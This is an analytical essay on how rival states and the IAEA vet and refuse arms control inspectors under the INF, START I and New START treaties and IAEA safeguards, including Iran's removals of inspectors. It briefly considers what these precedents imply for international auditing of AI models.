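# Joint Inspection by Rival States: Arms Control Practice and What It Implies for Auditing AI Models

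## Why rival states inspect each other and who the inspectors are

In arms control, joint inspection means that a state lets foreign officials into its military or nuclear sites to check whether it is keeping an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing this on a large scale in 1988, when officers from each country started visiting the other's missile bases and factories, and the United States and Russia continued the practice after the Soviet collapse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends its own staff to check nuclear material in civilian plants. Researchers now ask whether rival governments could examine an AI model in a similar way, and the answer depends a good deal on the details of how the older inspections worked.

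Rival states accept these inspections because a limit on weapons is worth little if neither side can tell whether the other observes it. Inspection also makes cheating more expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that a state that wants to cheat has to build or alter facilities to hide the work, and may end up less confident that the hidden weapons are effective. Each side also wants to learn about the other's arsenal. In November 2009, weeks before one of the main treaties expired, Senator Jon Kyl warned that the United States was about to lose a significant source of information on Russian forces, and that Russia would lose a similar source on American forces.

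### Two fears

The *inspecting party* is the state or agency that sends the inspectors, and it fears that the other side will cheat. The *host* is the state whose sites or weapons they examine, and it fears that the inspectors will spy.

American fears of cheating and Soviet fears of spying both concerned the same missile at Votkinsk, a Russian town with a missile factory. The US–Soviet treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20, which the factory had made, but not the longer-range SS-25, which it also made. Both were carried on trucks and launched from them. The Moscow Times (2012) recounts that American inspectors had to be sure no SS-20 was leaving the factory inside a slightly larger SS-25. Looking inside the missiles could have exposed details of the SS-25, the pride of the Soviet rocket forces, that the Americans didn't need to know under the treaty.

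American administrations have differed on how much certainty they need from verification. In the 1970s, officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they expected to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted to catch lesser violations as well and called its standard "effective" verification. In practice, the two standards were much the same. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, told senators in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence in the new treaty.

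Some Americans also feared that inspectors would spy. In March 1987 the Reagan administration proposed inspection terms that would have put 200 Soviets in between six and 14 American missile facilities, according to officials who spoke privately to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, questioned whether the benefits would outweigh the risk of espionage. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state must give the other's inspectors the same access it demands for its own.

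The host's usual first protection is the *in-country escort*, a group of its own officials who meet the inspectors on arrival, stay with them throughout and handle all their requests. The host can also strike individuals from the list of inspectors, under rules that vary by treaty.

Instruments need a different kind of protection. Suppose the two sides agree on a radiation detector that shows a green light if the object in front of it contains plutonium and a red light if it does not. The inspecting party worries that someone has rigged the detector to always show green. The host worries that a hidden memory chip could record a warhead's full radiation pattern, which reveals something about its design. *Authentication* is how the inspecting party satisfies itself that the detector reports true results and that nobody has tampered with it. *Certification* is how the host satisfies itself that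 the detector is safe to use in its facilities and will leak no secrets. Brotz, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reduces both to one test in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*: the equipment must do what the parties agreed it should do, and nothing more. The "nothing more" half is hard to prove for a device with software in it, since nobody can see what a program does by looking at the device.

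### What the treaties limited

Four arrangements supply most of the experience.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). Harahan reports in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, that ten-person teams could visit 130 sites on the Soviet side, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 on the American side. Harahan also reports that each country could keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one plant in the other, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah, for as long as 13 years.

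START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, cut each side's long-range forces to at most 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a history from a Vienna research centre, describes the treaty's checks as by far the most detailed up to that time. Inspectors could visit a missile base at short notice and confirm that a chosen missile carried no more warheads than its owner had declared.

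New START followed in 2010, with lower limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). The negotiators made inspections fewer and cheaper, partly because the Americans had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years by then and worried less about a secret stock. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and on-site inspections had stopped years earlier.

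IAEA *safeguards* cover nuclear material, not missiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors take measurements and samples and leave seals and cameras in place to check the declarations and establish that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. The agency concentrated on declared material in declared plants until 1991, when the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme showed the weakness of that approach. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives inspectors wider access and more information in the states that accept it.

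### Satellites and lists

Washington and Moscow always got more of their information about each other's weapons from what treaties call *national technical means* than from on-site visits. These are the satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment that each government operates from outside the other's territory. From 1972 the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and START I required both to leave certain weapons on display for a time so that satellites could record them.

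In addition to using satellites, each side gave the other a list of the numbers, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, updated it regularly and sent a notification when it moved a weapon. These lists greatly reduce the inspector's work. If the host has declared ten missiles at a base and the inspector finds an eleventh, she has evidence of a violation without having to count the whole arsenal.

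Inspectors do not have to visit every base. Suppose, for illustration, that a host declares 50 bases and has lied about five of them. Ten visits to bases picked at random will include at least one of the five about 69% of the time, and twenty visits will do so about 93% of the time. The host does not know which bases the inspectors will choose, so it has to weigh those odds before it lies. In practice, notifications far outnumber inspections. In New START's first eleven months, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, while the Americans made 16 inspections in Russia and the Russians made 17 in the United States.

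### Why Moscow refused, and what changed

American negotiators proposed on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years before they got it in a US–Soviet nuclear treaty. The longest quarrel was over nuclear testing. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Time magazine's chronology of the talks, Moscow offered three inspections in August 1960 against an American request for 20, then rejected inspection altogether in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

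In December 1962, Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year. In his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), John F. Kennedy agreed to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site, provided the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place. He acknowledged that a tremor might occur next to a secret defence installation, and called this a real problem. He also addressed a misunderstanding about numbers, since Khrushchev believed an American ambassador had mentioned two to four inspections, while the ambassador remembered saying eight to ten. Khrushchev replied in January that "in general, inspection is not necessary" and that he was offering two or three solely for the sake of an agreement.

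By spring 1963, Moscow would accept three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, which carried a joint American and British message, said this difference should not be impossible to resolve, but attributed it to "two different lines of reasoning". The difference in reasoning seems to have been the larger obstacle. Washington wanted enough visits to investigate the tremors its instruments could not explain, while Moscow saw any visit as a political concession and so could not derive a number from the evidence. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests and provided for no inspectors.

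The Soviet Union could refuse inspection without intending to cheat, because an equal exchange of visits reveals more about a secretive country than about one that already publishes a great deal about itself. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, said that the United States, as the more open society, had more to learn from access to Soviet plants than the Soviet Union had to learn from access to American ones. Satellites allowed both governments to put off on-site inspection. The arms agreements of the 1970s relied only on national technical means, which worked well enough for weapons that could be seen and counted from above. But the SS-20 missile was mobile and easy to conceal, and the United States would not sign a ban on it without inspectors on the ground.

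The Soviet Union came to accept inspection in stages. In 1985 it agreed to let the IAEA into two power reactors, though the State Department cautioned that the Soviet authorities had picked them and that they were among the country's least sensitive facilities (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets OK Nuclear Plant Checks; U.S. Cautiously Welcomes Offer*). The larger step came in 1986 at a 35-nation conference in Stockholm on military exercises in Europe. In August the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, said his government could accept on-site inspections. In September Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, came in person to accept inspection from the air, which the Los Angeles Times (1986) treated as the decisive concession.

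*Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) attributes the reversal to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience, and the negotiator at the talks. Together they overrode the KGB and the military. Hotta also argues that the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986 was not the decisive cause. If that is right, the change owed more to who held office in Moscow than to any new technique for protecting secrets during an inspection.

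The Stockholm agreement automatically opened any exercise of more than 17,000 troops to foreign observers. A state that suspected an unannounced one could demand an inspection, and the host had no right to refuse. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. Harahan counts five inspections in 1987, the first year. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspection of missiles too. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had the right to more than 340 inspections in the treaty's first full year.

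### Who does the inspecting

Under INF, START I and New START, the inspectors worked for the rival state's government, and many were military officers. Researchers call this party-on-party inspection. Neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil have also used it for civilian nuclear plants. The alternative is inspection by an international body. A treaty may create that body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with its inspectorate in The Hague, or the parties may use an existing one, as they did when they gave the IAEA the job of checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

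In 2026 several teams used a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University in Sweden to count how often each arrangement occurs. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found 99 verification mechanisms (separate provisions for checking compliance) in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015.

| Type of agreement | Parties inspect each other | Body created by the treaty | Existing outside body |
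|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral (61 mechanisms) | 58 (95%) | 3 in these two columns together | |
| Multilateral (38 mechanisms) | 53% | 26% | 21% |

The contrast arises partly because mutual inspection requires far more arrangements as more states take part. Two states need two sets of arrangements, while 190 states would need 35,910 if each inspected all the others. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), who worked from the same data, add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politics. This may be why international bodies are so prominent where suspicion is highest. Chennery and colleagues found that these bodies account for 21% of all mechanisms in the data but carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which are checks of a disputed declaration or activity.

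These numbers are weak evidence. They come from a two-day online research sprint in April 2026 with about 60 participants, some of them students, and the teams disagree on the size of the database (Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties). There are also only thirteen cases. More importantly, the numbers count treaty clauses, which states may never use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to invoke formal challenge inspections against a suspect backed by a great power.

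Having many provisions does not guarantee a treaty's survival either. In *Trust but Quantify*, another product of the sprint, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their written checks. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and INF at 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, even though it covers dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since both superpowers had the incentive and the means to demand strict checks of each other. The INF Treaty had the third-highest score but collapsed in 2019 amid mutual accusations of cheating.

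The sprint was meant to draw lessons for AI, and two teams drew different ones from the same counts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate and think bilateral exchanges will not be enough. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing the AI laboratories directly and build towards an international body over the longer term. But a government overseeing a laboratory is not inspecting a rival state, so mutual inspection under the missile treaties is still the closer precedent for two hostile powers examining one model.

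## Refusing named inspectors under the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties

Under the missile treaties, each government chose its own potential inspectors and sent the other a list of their names. The host government objected to those it would not accept and gave the rest visas. Inspection teams could include only people who remained on the list.

START I had the most detailed timetable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's inspection rules, *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the host received only an inspector's full name, date and place of birth, and passport number if there was one. The host had 20 days to agree or object. If it agreed, it had to issue a visa, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of receiving the name. It then heard nothing more until an inspection was coming. For a short-notice visit, it learned who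 was on the team at least 16 hours before they landed, and in most cases it learned which site they wanted to see at least four hours after they landed.

The host therefore finished vetting inspectors before it knew which sites they would visit. It could not object to a missile specialist on the grounds that she was about to visit a sensitive base, and it could not easily delay an inspection by disputing who was on the team.

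### The INF lists and the eight Soviets of 1988

Under the INF Treaty, each side drew up three lists of up to 200 people each: inspectors for short visits, staff for the factory gates in Votkinsk and Magna, and aircrew. The two governments had to exchange the lists within a day of the treaty taking effect.

The INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, worded the host's right of refusal differently for each list. If the host found a member of the gate staff "unacceptable", it had 20 days to tell the other side, which then deleted the name. The host did not have to give a reason. For short-visit inspectors and aircrew, the host had the same 20 days to notify the other side that it agreed to each person, and the protocol did not restrict its reasons for withholding agreement. Read literally, the protocol left the host as free to refuse short-visit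 inspectors and aircrew as gate staff.

Specific grounds appear only in a later paragraph, on removing people from the list of inspectors. The host could demand removal if it determined that someone had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory, or had ever been sentenced for a crime or expelled. Crimes and expulsions also counted if they occurred in a "basing country", an allied state where the missiles stood. These included Britain and West Germany on the American side and Czechoslovakia on the Soviet side. The United States could therefore bar a Soviet officer from inspecting a site in Utah because Britain had once expelled him.

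The United States used its power to refuse inspectors almost at once. In June 1988 it rejected eight Soviets whom it suspected of being spies, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988). Seven were bound for the gate at Magna, and the United States could refuse them without giving a reason. The eighth, who was on the list for short visits, was refused because the United States or one of its allies had earlier declared him *persona non grata*, meaning a foreign official whom a government will no longer accept. American officials seem to have already been applying the grounds for removing inspectors from the list when they vetted new short-visit inspectors, although the treaty text did not require them to.

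Counter-intelligence officials considered Magna the most exposed of the inspected sites. One official told the newspaper that the Soviets had agents and listening posts on both coasts, "but none in middle America". Others imagined that a Soviet engineer could buy equipment at a local electronics shop and turn it into an eavesdropping device in his private quarters, which American guards had no right to enter.

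Some people in American intelligence, though, preferred to let known agents in and watch whom they met. The eight refusals may therefore understate how many intelligence officers the Americans had spotted on the Soviet lists.

Moscow refused none of the roughly 450 Americans whom Washington proposed. As far as the newspaper could learn, it did not complain about the eight either, though it did complain about how thoroughly the Americans searched its inspectors' luggage. Moscow could have objected to some of the Americans, such as Ritter, whose background was in Marine Corps intelligence, and it could have refused him without giving a reason. In *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today*, Ritter (2019) recalls reaching Votkinsk with a five-person advance team on 1 July 1988, the day inspections began.

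### Why START I protected visitors more than monitors

START I allowed 400 inspectors and 300 monitors, the treaty's term for people stationed for long periods at a factory gate. The host could refuse an inspector only if the person was under indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction, or had been expelled by the host. States have a far broader right to refuse IAEA inspectors. Under START I, the host could still object to any monitor or aircrew member it found unacceptable.

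American officials wrote that inspectors were a smaller counter-intelligence worry than monitors because inspectors spent less time in the country and had less freedom to move around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* reproduces their commentary.

Other rules also treated monitors differently from inspectors. Escorts had to accompany inspectors throughout their stay, but had the right, not the duty, to accompany monitors. INF gate staff could make leisure trips up to 50 kilometres from the site with the escort's permission. Under START I the host could not enter the monitors' offices or living quarters, which the negotiators agreed included the adjoining attics and basements. The host did have a right to an escorted visit to the operations centre, the only exception.

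A second possible reason, though this is inference, is that refusing an inspector at the gate probably disrupted the inspecting party's work less than refusing one for a short visit. Some of the Americans at Votkinsk were civilian contractors from Hughes Technical Services, and the early work there was largely measuring railcars with a tape. If the host turned down one candidate, the rest of the crew could keep watch while the United States found another. A team visiting a base for a day needs its interpreters and specialists that day. The argument is weaker when the gate has complicated equipment, as Votkinsk later did with its X-ray machine, because a technician who can repair it is also hard to replace.

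Once the host had accepted a monitor, it could no longer remove that person at will. It had to show either a ground that would also justify removing an inspector or a breach of the inspection rules, and it had to state its reason. The host did not have to give a reason when it refused a newly proposed candidate. This was true even for inspectors, whom it could lawfully refuse on only a few grounds, so the proposing side might not learn why its candidate had been refused.

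START I also let each side amend its lists only once every 21 days, adding at most 30 inspectors and 25 monitors each time. This was partly to limit the work for the FBI, which had to run a background check on every Soviet name. The negotiators set the ceilings of 400 inspectors and 300 monitors to allow a big enough pool of people without making the checks unmanageable. Aircrew had no ceiling because staff turnover in the American military airlift service was so high.

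### What New START changed

New START dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates, so it had no monitors. It allowed each side 300 inspectors. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official American commentary, the host could still object to an inspector on the three grounds from START I. It could also object to anyone it had previously had removed for breaking the inspection rules.

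The extra ground for refusal closed a small gap. Under START I, a host could demand an inspector's removal from the list for breaking the rules, but could not refuse a newly proposed inspector for that reason. On paper, a government could recall an offender, wait a few weeks and propose him again, and the host would have had to accept him and then demand his removal a second time.

| | INF | START I | New START |
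|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum on each list | 200 short-visit inspectors, 200 gate staff, 200 aircrew | 400 inspectors, 300 monitors, no limit on aircrew | 300 inspectors, no fixed limit on aircrew |
| Grounds for refusing a new short-visit inspector | None specified | Indictment, conviction or expulsion | The same three, or earlier removal for breaking the rules |
| Refusing new gate staff | Host finds them "unacceptable" | Host finds them "unacceptable" | No gate staff |
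| New inspectors per amendment | No separate limit | 30, once every 21 days | 30, once every 45 days |

Under START I, the host needed a specific ground to remove an aircrew member it had already accepted. But New START's detailed rules, reproduced in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, allow the host to do so whenever it decides that the person is unacceptable. This change probably mattered little to the inspections, because aircrew did not inspect anything and teams could also arrive on scheduled commercial flights.

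### Immunity and recall

Under START I, a host could not arrest or detain an inspector it had let in. The treaty gave inspectors, monitors and aircrew the same personal inviolability that diplomats have under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, and their papers had the same protection. They were also immune from prosecution, and only their own government could waive that immunity. For official acts, the immunity continued after they went home. Without these protections, a host could have jailed an inspector who found something embarrassing, or searched his notes.

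Inspectors still had to obey local law and could not do business for profit. But if an inspector broke the law, the host's practical remedy was to send him home.

For smaller breaches under New START, the escort would raise the matter with the team leader, who had to prevent it from happening again. If they could not settle it on the spot, the escort could write a complaint in the inspection report and the team leader could add a reply. The team leader had the same right to complain about the escorts.

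To have an inspector recalled, the host notified the other government that it had established one of the permitted grounds. That government then had to bring the inspector home promptly and take the name off the list. All three treaties let the host determine the facts and required the recall even if the other side disagreed. This made "violated the conditions" a more flexible ground than it looks. A host could decide that an inspector had wandered too far from the escort and have him out of the country while the two governments were still arguing about it. A host that did this often would invite the same treatment of its own inspectors.

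### Expulsion as a way to create a ground

One weakness in the limits on refusal is that the host controls some of the grounds. The Vienna Convention allows a government to expel a diplomat at any time without giving a reason, and under INF, START I and New START, the host could refuse anyone it had ever expelled. A host could therefore keep a particular embassy officer off future inspection teams by expelling him and then objecting when his name came up. An indictment could serve the same purpose, since it doesn't require a conviction.

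The eighth Soviet in 1988 was kept off the inspection list because he had earlier been expelled or refused entry. This may not have been a deliberate use of the tactic, since nothing in the Los Angeles Times' account suggests that anyone had acted against him with inspections in mind. The tactic works mainly against people who have held a post in the host country, and a country that expels the other side's diplomats usually has some of its own expelled in return.

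Unfortunately, the people with such postings are often the best inspectors. According to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the American officers had experience as military attachés, specialists in a foreign region or weapons experts. An attaché works in an embassy and reports on the host country's armed forces. He knows the language and the equipment, but he is also among the first to be expelled when two governments quarrel over spying. A round of expulsions over an unrelated scandal could therefore deprive an inspection agency of several of its most useful people, even if nobody intended that.

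### How many refusals a list can absorb

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were Type Two, mostly at places such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. A team had at most ten members, so a year's inspections had at most 18 × 10 = 180 places to fill. Even if no inspector travelled twice, a list of 300 would have 120 more people than needed, so the host could have struck off 40% of the list and the other side could still have filled every team.

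The margin was wider than that, because inspectors could travel more than once. Each side could have only one inspection under way in the other's country at a time, so a single team of ten could in principle have made all 18 visits. A government could also replace the inspectors it lost. It could amend its list every 45 days, or eight times a year, which was enough to propose 240 new inspectors.

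The United States had fewer spare inspectors at the start of INF. The American inspection agency trained 20 teams for the first inspections in the summer of 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, and the treaty allowed ten people on each. If every team was full and nobody served on two, the teams included all 200 inspectors on the list.

Refusing names is thus a poor way to stop inspections outright, and a host has simpler means. JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) reported that Russia complained in August 2022 about restrictions on the flights that carried its inspectors to the United States.

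Refusals can do much more damage if the host chooses whom to refuse. The first American team into the Soviet Union had a chief, a deputy, linguists, missile specialists and experts in other areas, and they could not all do one another's jobs. New START required at least two members of each team to speak the host's language. A team of ten could split into as many as five pairs at the site, so with only two Russian speakers, three pairs would have had to rely on the host's interpreters.

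Suppose a list of 300 inspectors includes twelve trained on the radiation detectors used to confirm that an object on a missile is not nuclear. Nine refusals made at random would remove fewer than one of these specialists on average (9 × 12/300 = 0.36), while nine aimed at them would remove 75% of the specialists but only 3% of the list. If each of the ten Type One teams needs a specialist, the remaining three would each have to make three or four trips a year, and one illness could leave a team without anyone who understands the detector.

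The lists of names gave no job titles, so a host could not identify the specialists from them alone. But its intelligence services knew something about many of the people listed, and its escorts could see who handled which instrument. Under START I and New START, a host that had identified the best detector operator still could not remove her from the list because of her skill. The INF Treaty did not give gate staff this protection when their names were first submitted to the host.

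## Refusing inspectors sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency

A state can reject an expert when the IAEA first proposes her as an inspector, or remove her after ten years of visits, without giving a reason. Under START I, by contrast, a host had to admit the other side's best detector operator even after identifying her.

States have been able to refuse inspectors for almost as long as the IAEA has existed. Under rules that its governing board put into effect in June 1961, a state could object to an inspector at any time, and the agency then had to propose someone else.

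### How designation works

An IAEA inspector is an international civil servant, but she cannot work in a country until its government has accepted her by name. The agency calls this approval *designation*. The procedure comes from *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, an IAEA text from the early 1970s that is the template for the safeguards agreements of states without nuclear weapons.

To propose an inspector, the agency's Director General writes to the government with the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts the person. The Director General may designate only people the government has accepted, so a government that never answers has in effect refused.

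The IAEA tells the host who the specialists are and which countries they come from, so the host learns much more about a candidate than a host did from START I's lists, which gave only names.

The host state can also withdraw its consent later by asking the Director General to end an inspector's designation. The Director General must confirm the withdrawal immediately, and the model agreement doesn't require the state to give a reason.

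The right to withdraw consent matters more because the agency's notice of a routine inspection names both the inspectors and the plant. The notice arrives at least 24 hours ahead for plants with the most sensitive material and a week ahead for most others. Under START I, vetting was over before notice was given, but nothing in the IAEA text prevents a government from learning that a centrifuge expert is due at its enrichment plant and removing her from the list the same day. The agency's main protection is that it may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

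The one exception to prior consent covers the agency's check of a state's opening declaration of its nuclear material, which it has to make when a safeguards agreement first takes effect. The two sides should complete designations for that work within 30 days if they can. If they can't, the agency designates inspectors temporarily, so a state cannot postpone its first inspection by being slow to approve them.

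### What the Additional Protocol changed

The Additional Protocol of 1997 made a state's silence count as acceptance of an inspector, reversing the earlier rule. Under Article 11, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces in its treaty handbook, the Director General notifies the state that the agency's board has approved an official as an inspector. The official is designated unless the state rejects them within three months. That period starts seven days after the agency sends the notice by registered mail, so a government cannot claim that the notice never arrived.

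A state can also use visa delays or refusals to keep out an inspector it has formally accepted. The older model agreement required states only to issue visas "as quickly as possible". Article 12 of the protocol requires them to issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of the request.

These changes help when a government is slow or disorganised but do little against one that wants to obstruct. A state that rejects three candidates in a row, each on the last permitted day, uses up 90 days under the old rule and nine months under the new one.

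The protocol also did not change a state's right to withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American commentary on the country's own protocol, describes Article 11 as an improved procedure and notes that the United States can still withdraw its acceptance of inspectors "as needed". Reluctant states were therefore not the only ones that wanted this right.

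### The Board's review of repeated refusals

The Board of Governors, a body of 35 member governments that oversees the agency, guards against abuse of the right to refuse inspectors. Paragraph 9 of the model agreement requires the IAEA to obtain the state's consent to each inspector it designates and to offer an alternative if the state objects. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The 1961 rules had a similar clause.

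Iran's version, Article 9 of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the model closely. It does not define "repeated" or specify how much refusals must hamper inspections to trigger the Board's review. The sentence on repeated refusals also refers to refusals "to accept the designation" of inspectors, while the sentence before it covers objections both to new candidates and to people already designated. A government could argue that the Board may review only refusals of new candidates. That reading would be narrow, and the agency could reply that removing an inspector amounts to a refusal, but the wording is unclear enough to allow the dispute.

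The IAEA's Board of Governors cannot force a state to accept an inspector. It can tell the state that some action is "essential and urgent" and call on it to act without delay. If it finds that the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. Both powers apply to safeguards disputes in general, and neither restores the designation of an inspector the state has refused.

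### Iran's refusals

In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it, Iran asked the agency to withdraw 38 inspectors. The agency played down the request. *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (Fleming, 2007) called the designation of inspectors a confidential matter between the agency and the country concerned, and said the agency still had enough inspectors to do its work.

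On 10 June 2010, the day after another round of Security Council sanctions, Iran objected to two inspectors who had recently worked in the country and said they had reported incorrectly on its nuclear programme. In *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the IAEA expressed full confidence in both and called its report of 31 May "fully accurate". In September the Director General, Yukiya Amano, asked Iran to reconsider. He made the same request about its decision of January 2007, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010), so the earlier removals still stood three and a half years later.

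Iran's 2010 objection is worrying because it was based on what two inspectors had written. Under START I, a host could not remove an inspector for writing something it disputed. Under the IAEA's rules it can, and other inspectors will know this when they write their own reports. Iran may have sincerely believed that the two had made a mistake, but the rules allow a host to remove inspectors whether or not what they wrote was accurate.

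On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew the designations of several more inspectors, having recently removed another. Grossi, Amano's successor, said Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Those removed included experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", the process that can turn uranium into reactor fuel or, taken further, into material for a bomb. To take over all their work, the remaining members of the core group would each have to do about 50% more.

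Grossi accepted that the agreement "formally permitted" the step, but complained that Iran had used its right in a way that directly and severely affected inspections. He called the measure "disproportionate and unprecedented". "Unprecedented" is hard to reconcile with 2007, when Iran had rejected far more inspectors. The effect seems to have been new, since the agency said in 2007 that it could manage, but said in 2023 that it had lost inspectors it could not easily replace.

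Iran gave its position in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). It called the power to object at any time a "sovereign prerogative" under Article 9 and denied that using it had any effect on inspections. Iran said it had accepted 14 new inspectors since the removals and that 120 people in total were available to the agency. It also objected to Grossi's language, telling him to report "factually and not sentimentally", and accused his critics of politicising the exercise of a legitimate right.

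Iran is right about the law, as Grossi had conceded. Its numbers are less convincing. The 120 are all the inspectors Iran would admit, whereas Grossi was counting a much smaller group who knew the enrichment plants well, so both counts can be accurate. Fourteen newcomers may be competent and still not notice recent changes to the piping. Accepting them also helped Iran, because a state that keeps approving replacements can say that it has not "repeatedly refused" anyone and that no inspection has been impeded.

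The Board took almost nine months to ask for the inspectors back. Within three days of the removals, France, Germany, Britain and the United States had demanded an immediate reversal in a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023). The Board adopted its resolution on 5 June 2024. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), the Board used the phrase "essential and urgent" only for a dispute over unexplained uranium particles and merely called upon Iran to reverse the removals. Iran answered the next day that its position was unchanged and would remain so.

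That November, while Grossi was in Tehran, Iran agreed only to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors, not to restore the ones it had removed. The argument over names has mattered less since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and the agency pulled out all its inspectors for safety. Some returned from August 2025, but Iran now decides on access visit by visit, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Designating an inspector is of little use while Iran keeps the site closed. In September 2026 it rejected a return to routine inspections, as Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reported from the Iranian side. Three weeks later, Grossi told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that inspectors could go to Iran immediately if it asked for them (*IAEA Ready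 to Immediately Deploy Inspectors to Iran If Requested*, 2026).

### Nationality and the neutral agency

One argument for an international inspectorate is that its inspectors work for the agency, not for a rival government, so the host has less reason to fear them and less excuse to dismiss their findings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues relied on the second point when they recommended a neutral secretariat.

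*IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, reported the nationalities of the inspectors Iran removed in 2023 and presented their removal as an apparent response to a hostile statement at the IAEA's Board. World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* recounts that two days before the removals, France, Germany and Britain had announced that they would keep sanctions on Iran that were due to lapse in October under the 2015 nuclear deal. On this account, Iran punished the French and German governments by removing international officials who were citizens of those countries.

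The account comes from one outlet's unnamed sources, and it is hard to check because the agency keeps designations confidential. Iran's foreign ministry blamed the Western powers for misusing the Board but did not say that Iran had picked the inspectors by nationality. Iran may instead have picked them for their expertise. Few countries enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and France and Germany are among them, so a government trying to remove the best enrichment specialists might well remove French and German inspectors. Iran could also have had both motives, and outsiders cannot tell from the refusals which explanation is right.

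A host may have a real security concern about an inspector's nationality, which a neutral employer reduces but doesn't remove. The safeguards agreement forbids the agency to share what it learns with any state, but an inspector will probably return to their home country one day. Iraq made a similar objection to Americans on UN inspection teams in the 1990s.

The agency has an advantage over a rival state when a host objects to an inspector's nationality, because it can send a Brazilian or a Korean instead. The United States could only have replaced one American with another. But because the agency nearly always has a substitute, the host can present each refusal as harmless. The agency then has to argue that it is losing experience, which is harder to prove than a shortage of inspectors.

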